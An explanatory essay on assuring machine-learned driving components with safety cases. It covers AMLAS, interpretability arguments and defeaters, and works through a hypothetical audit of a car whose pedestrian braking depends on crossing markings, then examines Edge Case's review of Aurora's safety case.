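In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work on a learned component into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers produce evidence and the part of the safety argument that uses it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking component, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

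Explanations are most useful at the verification stage. AMLAS requires the people who verify a model to be sufficiently independent of its developers and to log the reason for each test. If a heatmap highlights crossing markings, the auditor adds streets without markings to the tests and logs the heatmap as the reason. The safety case cites only the test results, so an unfaithful heatmap wastes some simulator time but does not weaken the argument.

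After a failed test, the developers may have to return to any earlier stage, including the requirements. One example in AMLAS requires an object detector to identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing when the car is 50 metres away. A car that depends on crossing markings could pass every test of this requirement, because the requirement does not cover people who cross elsewhere. Its developers would need to rewrite the requirement before collecting more data or retraining the network.

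### Explanations as support for a claim about mechanism

AMLAS requires at least one verification activity, such as testing or a mathematical proof, for each safety requirement. Developers can add other kinds of evidence if they justify them, which leaves room for explanations.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a template for such a justification. Its top claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developers have to show that the explanation method is of the right type and faithful enough, that the right people receive its explanations at the right time and place, and that the format suits them. For the crossing audit, the claim and its support might look like this:

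| Part of the template | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Heatmaps show which visible cues affect braking | Error rates from a blind trial with planted defects |
| Context | Two trained readers receive the heatmaps for the release build before approval | Dated audit plan and software hash |
| Format | The readers interpret the heatmaps correctly | Scores for predicting the car's behaviour in new scenes |

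Even with good evidence for every row, this argument shows only that people can find out what the model responds to. A car that brakes only at painted crossings could be perfectly interpretable and still unsafe. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves.

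### Explanations as defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of a safety case. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method for building more rigorous safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed the method in *Assurance 2.0*, partly to counter confirmation bias. People who build a case for a system tend to look for evidence that supports it, so the method requires them to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one.

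*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of defeater. Suppose the manufacturer claims that its car brakes for pedestrians throughout the ODD, and supports this with 1,000 difficult simulated encounters in which the car braked 988 times:

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undermining | The evidence | The simulator draws pedestrians with unnaturally sharp outlines |
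| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | 985 of the 1,000 encounters took place at painted crossings |
| Rebutting | The claim itself | The car fails to brake for 54 of 150 pedestrians on unmarked roads |

Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for both of the first two kinds.

A heatmap that highlights the markings is at first an undercutting defeater, because it gives a reason to doubt that tests at crossings apply elsewhere. If the auditor removes the markings and the car no longer brakes reliably, that result is a rebutting defeater. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until its developers have refuted each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

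In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to the development of end-to-end driving models. The team, which includes a Wayve employee, reports that handling defeaters and confirmation bias in practice remains a weakness of the method.

### Why a confirmed defect counts for more than a clean explanation

If an explanation suggests a defect and a test confirms it, an auditor can reasonably recommend refusing approval. But the auditor should give little weight to an explanation that shows nothing wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that one strong defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a safety case, is enough to make the case against a system, while the case for it has to deal with every defeater.

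They also describe a way to measure how strongly evidence e supports a claim c over its opposite, which they take from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim:

K = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

K is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements to exact numbers, but a calculation helps test the argument.

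In the invented trial with planted defects, the reader cleared 70% of the sound models and 20% of the defective ones. As evidence that a model has none of the planted defects, a clean reading therefore scores

K = (0.70 − 0.20) / (0.70 + 0.20) ≈ 0.56.

A flag scores (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.80 + 0.30) ≈ 0.45 as evidence that the model has such a defect. By this measure, a clean reading is slightly stronger evidence that the defect is absent than a flag is that it is present, so the explanations themselves cannot account for the difference in weight.

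This is partly because only a flag gives the auditor a specific cue to test next. If the auditor removes that cue and the car fails to brake for 54 of 150 pedestrians, the claim that it brakes for at least 98% of them is almost certainly false, and K for that claim is close to −1.

A clean reading also supports a narrower claim than the safety case needs. Suppose that a quarter of all unsafe systems have a defect like those in the trial, while the rest are unsafe for other reasons and look clean as often as safe systems do. The probability that an unsafe system looks clean is then 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.575. As evidence that the system is safe, a clean reading scores only

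K = (0.70 − 0.575) / (0.70 + 0.575) ≈ 0.10.

On the same assumptions, an unconfirmed flag scores 0.17 as evidence that the system is unsafe. This is also weak evidence, so an auditor should not recommend refusal based on a heatmap alone.

Test runs distinguish reliable systems from unreliable ones much better than heatmaps do. A system that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 74% chance of passing 300 independent runs without a failure, while one that fails once in 20 has a chance of about one in five million. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that tests can reveal defects in an AI system but cannot prove their absence. Unlike a clean heatmap, though, 300 runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate in scenes like those tested.

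An explanation can also help the manufacturer's case if the suspicion it raises turns out to be wrong. If the auditor removes the markings and the car brakes just as reliably, the safety case gains a refuted defeater and 150 successful runs on unmarked roads. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend basing confidence partly on how many potential defeaters the developers have eliminated and how serious they were.

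### Extending test results to untested scenes

The best argument for requiring explanations was that an authority always approves a system for more situations than anyone has tested. Engineers trust a bridge to carry loads it was never tested with because they understand how steel behaves. By analogy, evidence about how a driving system works internally would help engineers design tests and would also justify applying the results to the rest of the ODD.

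Ward and Habli write that global explanation methods, which describe a whole model, support assurance because they allow reasoning about all possible future outcomes. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include mechanistic evidence among seven types of evidence for safety cases, but they say the internal mechanisms of large neural networks cannot yet be interpreted causally.

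The argument is right that test results need extra support before anyone applies them to untested scenes. In Assurance 2.0, that support is a side claim, for example that none of the differences between tested and untested streets affects braking. A heatmap of one decision cannot establish this. A global explanation might, but many global methods replace the network with a simpler approximation. Ward and Habli acknowledge that approximations may not be accurate in every case, and nobody can check them against the network's behaviour in scenes where it has not been run.

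Facts about a system's architecture provide better support. Ward and Habli discuss a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease with two networks, one that turns a scan into a map of tissue types and another that makes the diagnosis from that map. For any scan, the second network cannot respond to anything the map leaves out. Similarly, a planner that receives only a list of pedestrians and vehicles has no direct access to crossing markings on any street. The perception system might still use the markings to decide what counts as a pedestrian, so this fact rules out reliance on them only within the planner.

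Mathematical proofs can also cover untested inputs, but often not the ones an auditor cares about. Hawkins and colleagues note that proving a network tolerates tiny changes to the pixels of one image gives little evidence of how it will perform in rain.

The auditor can test a claim about how a learned behaviour works by using it to make predictions. If braking depends only on the pedestrian and the car's speed, the car should brake equally well on new streets with different parked cars, lamps and road surfaces. Each correct prediction makes it more reasonable to apply the results to other streets. An explanation can suggest which conditions to vary, but the support for the claim comes from the car's behaviour.

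### From the crossing finding to a verdict

The finding defeats the manufacturer's claim that its car brakes for pedestrians throughout the ODD, which includes streets without crossings. Before recommending a decision, the auditor needs to know whether the effect occurs outside the simulator and how often it would matter.

The auditor first replaces the markings with the outline of a parking bay. The car brakes in 95 of 150 runs, about as often as on bare road, so the editing is unlikely to be the cause. On a test track, the car brakes for a moving dummy in 48 of 60 runs without markings (80%, with a 95% interval of 68% to 88%) and in all 60 runs with temporary markings. The fault therefore also occurs outside the simulator, though the simulator seems to exaggerate it.

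The manufacturer plans to run 50 cars for 200 kilometres a day each, or 10,000 kilometres a day in total. In its logs, a pedestrian steps into the road away from a crossing about once every 2,000 kilometres. The fleet would meet about five such pedestrians a day and, at the failure rate measured on the track, fail to brake for one of them. Some of the pedestrians the cars fail to brake for would step back in time, but the authority cannot base an approval on that.

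The authority could approve the system and monitor it. The service could then start immediately, and monitoring can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. This approach works well for remaining doubts about rare events, but here the fault is already known, and a pedestrian would be in danger each time it was observed again.

Restricting the ODD would avoid the fault without changing the network, so the existing test results would still apply. Restricting it to streets with painted crossings would not work because people also cross between the crossings, as the woman in Tempe did. Only 40 of the 400 kilometres of road in the proposed ODD have fences or barriers that keep pedestrians out. A service limited to those roads might be safe but of little commercial use.

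Retraining is the only option that could make the car safe on the other 360 kilometres, but it takes time and produces a new network that needs its own evidence. Refusing approval protects the public in the meantime and gives the manufacturer a strong reason to fix the fault. However, an outright refusal would also keep the car off roads where the fault may not matter.

The auditor therefore recommends refusing approval for the ODD as proposed, but the manufacturer can apply separately for the 40 kilometres of fenced road. For the rest of the ODD, the manufacturer has to retrain the network and submit it for another audit. Monitoring becomes appropriate after the new version has passed.

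### The entry in the audit report

The entry for this finding might read as follows:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding 7 | Braking for pedestrians depends on crossing markings. |
| Software | Release 4.2. Annex A gives the hash of the tested file. |
| Claim affected | Claim 3.1: the car brakes for pedestrians who step into the road anywhere in the ODD. |
| Effect on the claim | A confirmed rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false. |
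| Origin of the suspicion | Two readers independently flagged the markings in 31 of 100 heatmaps of braking decisions. |
| Simulator test | With a pedestrian present, the car braked in 149 of 150 runs with markings and 96 of 150 without. The difference is 35 percentage points (95% interval 28 to 43). With other paint in place of the markings, it braked in 95 of 150. |
| Track test | The car braked in 60 of 60 runs with markings and 48 of 60 without. |
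| Exposure | The planned fleet would meet about five pedestrians a day away from crossings. |
| Access | The auditors ran the release build in the manufacturer's simulator. They did not have the network's weights. |
| Limits | The auditors tested adult pedestrians on dry roads. They did not test children, rain or snow. |
| Recommendation | Refuse approval for the proposed ODD. Consider the 40 km of fenced road only on a separate application. |
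| Conditions for closing the finding | A retrained version brakes in 3,000 different unmarked street scenes and 60 track runs without a failure. It passes all four versions of the crossing experiment, including those without a pedestrian. |
| Validity | These results apply only to release 4.2. The auditors will test any later version for the same fault. |

The heatmaps appear in only one row, and the recommendation would stand without it. If only that row supports a finding, the auditor should record the finding as an open suspicion and test it before reaching a verdict.

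Passing 3,000 independent runs would indicate a failure rate below about one in 1,000. At five encounters a day, that is less than one failure every 200 days. The runs take 25 hours on one simulator at 30 seconds each, but building 3,000 different scenes takes much longer.

### After a software update

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why old evidence can become worthless. In their example, engineers have checked a tool for judging test results, but only on the previous version of a system. The system's requirements have since changed slightly. Without further information, the old check provides no evidence of how well the tool handles the new requirements, so K is zero.

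The same applies to a driving network after retraining. A clean heatmap from the old weights may be just as likely whether or not the new network has a shortcut. If the engineers changed the network only slightly, the old results still provide some information, but the auditor cannot tell how much without testing the new version. The audit results fare differently:

| Result of the first audit | After retraining |
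|---|---|
| Heatmaps, counterfactuals and concept directions | They lapse, and the auditor computes them again wherever the safety case relies on them. |
| Measured failure rates | They lapse, and the auditor repeats the tests. |
| Confirmed defects | They become suspicions, and the auditor repeats the experiments that confirmed them. |
| Error rates from planted defects | They remain usable if the architecture and the explanation method are the same. |
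| Facts about architecture | They hold until the developers change the architecture. |
| Audit questions and pass criteria | The auditor can reuse them, but with new scenes. |

The auditor needs new scenes because the manufacturer has seen the old ones and may fix the system's failures only in those, a risk Hawkins and colleagues also warn about.

Retraining a learned system can make a particular failure disappear, but developers cannot confine the change to that failure, as they often can when they correct a line of code. When Cardiel and colleagues retrained their highway planner without speed data, for example, it collided less often but predicted distances worse. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) goes too far in arguing that, because developers do not know where in the network an error arose, they cannot fix individual bugs at all.

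Suppose the manufacturer retrains its network on thousands of scenes in which pedestrians step out on unmarked streets. The auditor repeats the crossing experiment:

| | Markings | No markings |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 148 of 150 braked | 147 of 150 braked |
| No pedestrian | 10 of 150 braked | 21 of 150 braked |

The original fault has almost gone, but the car now brakes for no reason in 14% of runs on empty unmarked roads, compared with 0.7% before. A car behind could run into it. The auditor finds parked cars in 19 of the 21 scenes where the car braked for no reason, and learns that most of the pedestrians in the new training data stepped out from between parked cars. The network may have replaced one shortcut with another. To find out, the auditor has to test the car with pedestrians on unmarked streets without parked cars, where the new version may still fail to brake. An audit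 that repeated only the failed test would have missed the new problem.

The safety case also has to change after approval. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) requires a process for monitoring and updating the argument after deployment. Lee and colleagues note that when an AI application is built on another company's model, the supplier may update the model without the application owner's control. A car manufacturer that buys its driving network can avoid this by requiring the supplier to announce every change and by blocking installation until the necessary tests are complete.

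### Edge Case's review of Aurora

Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, hired the engineering firm Edge Case in the first quarter of 2026 to review its safety case. After three months, Edge Case concluded that the case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole safety case but checked only a sample of its claims, which it chose itself. It compared Aurora's work with safety elements from NHTSA and with standards including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. The press release says the review confirmed that Aurora's safety claims "are backed by hard facts", but it does not say how many claims Edge Case sampled or whether it chose them at random. Even if Edge Case had drawn, say, 60 claims at random and found good evidence for all of them, up to 5% of all the claims could still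 lack such evidence, or 50 in a safety case with 1,000 claims. The release does not mention any weaknesses that Edge Case found or any remaining doubts.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. The release discloses this and says that he has no part in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. It does not mention that he had also helped to finance the firm. *Edge Case Research secures funding to develop AV safety assessment software* (Symonds, 2019) reports that Urmson and the simulation company ANSYS led a 2019 round that brought the firm's funding to US$7 million, when it was called Edge Case Research. These ties do not show that the review was biased. But Hawkins and colleagues advise that the more critical a model is, the more independent its verification should be, if necessary with a separate organisation doing it. An authority could reasonably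 want a second opinion from a firm without these ties.

Neither the release nor the trade press report *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* mentions explanation methods or evidence about what Aurora's learned models respond to. According to the trade press report, a safety case usually contains engineering analyses, simulation results, track tests and data from real roads. The public cannot tell whether Aurora used explanations internally or whether Edge Case examined them.

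Reviews of this kind are still new. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had spent several months auditing its safety case and remote assistance programmes. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) finds that systematic methods for evaluating the safety cases of autonomous vehicles remain underdeveloped, although companies have put considerable effort into writing the cases. Future reviewers could make their conclusions easier to judge by publishing how many claims they checked, how they chose them, and which defeaters they refuted or left open.
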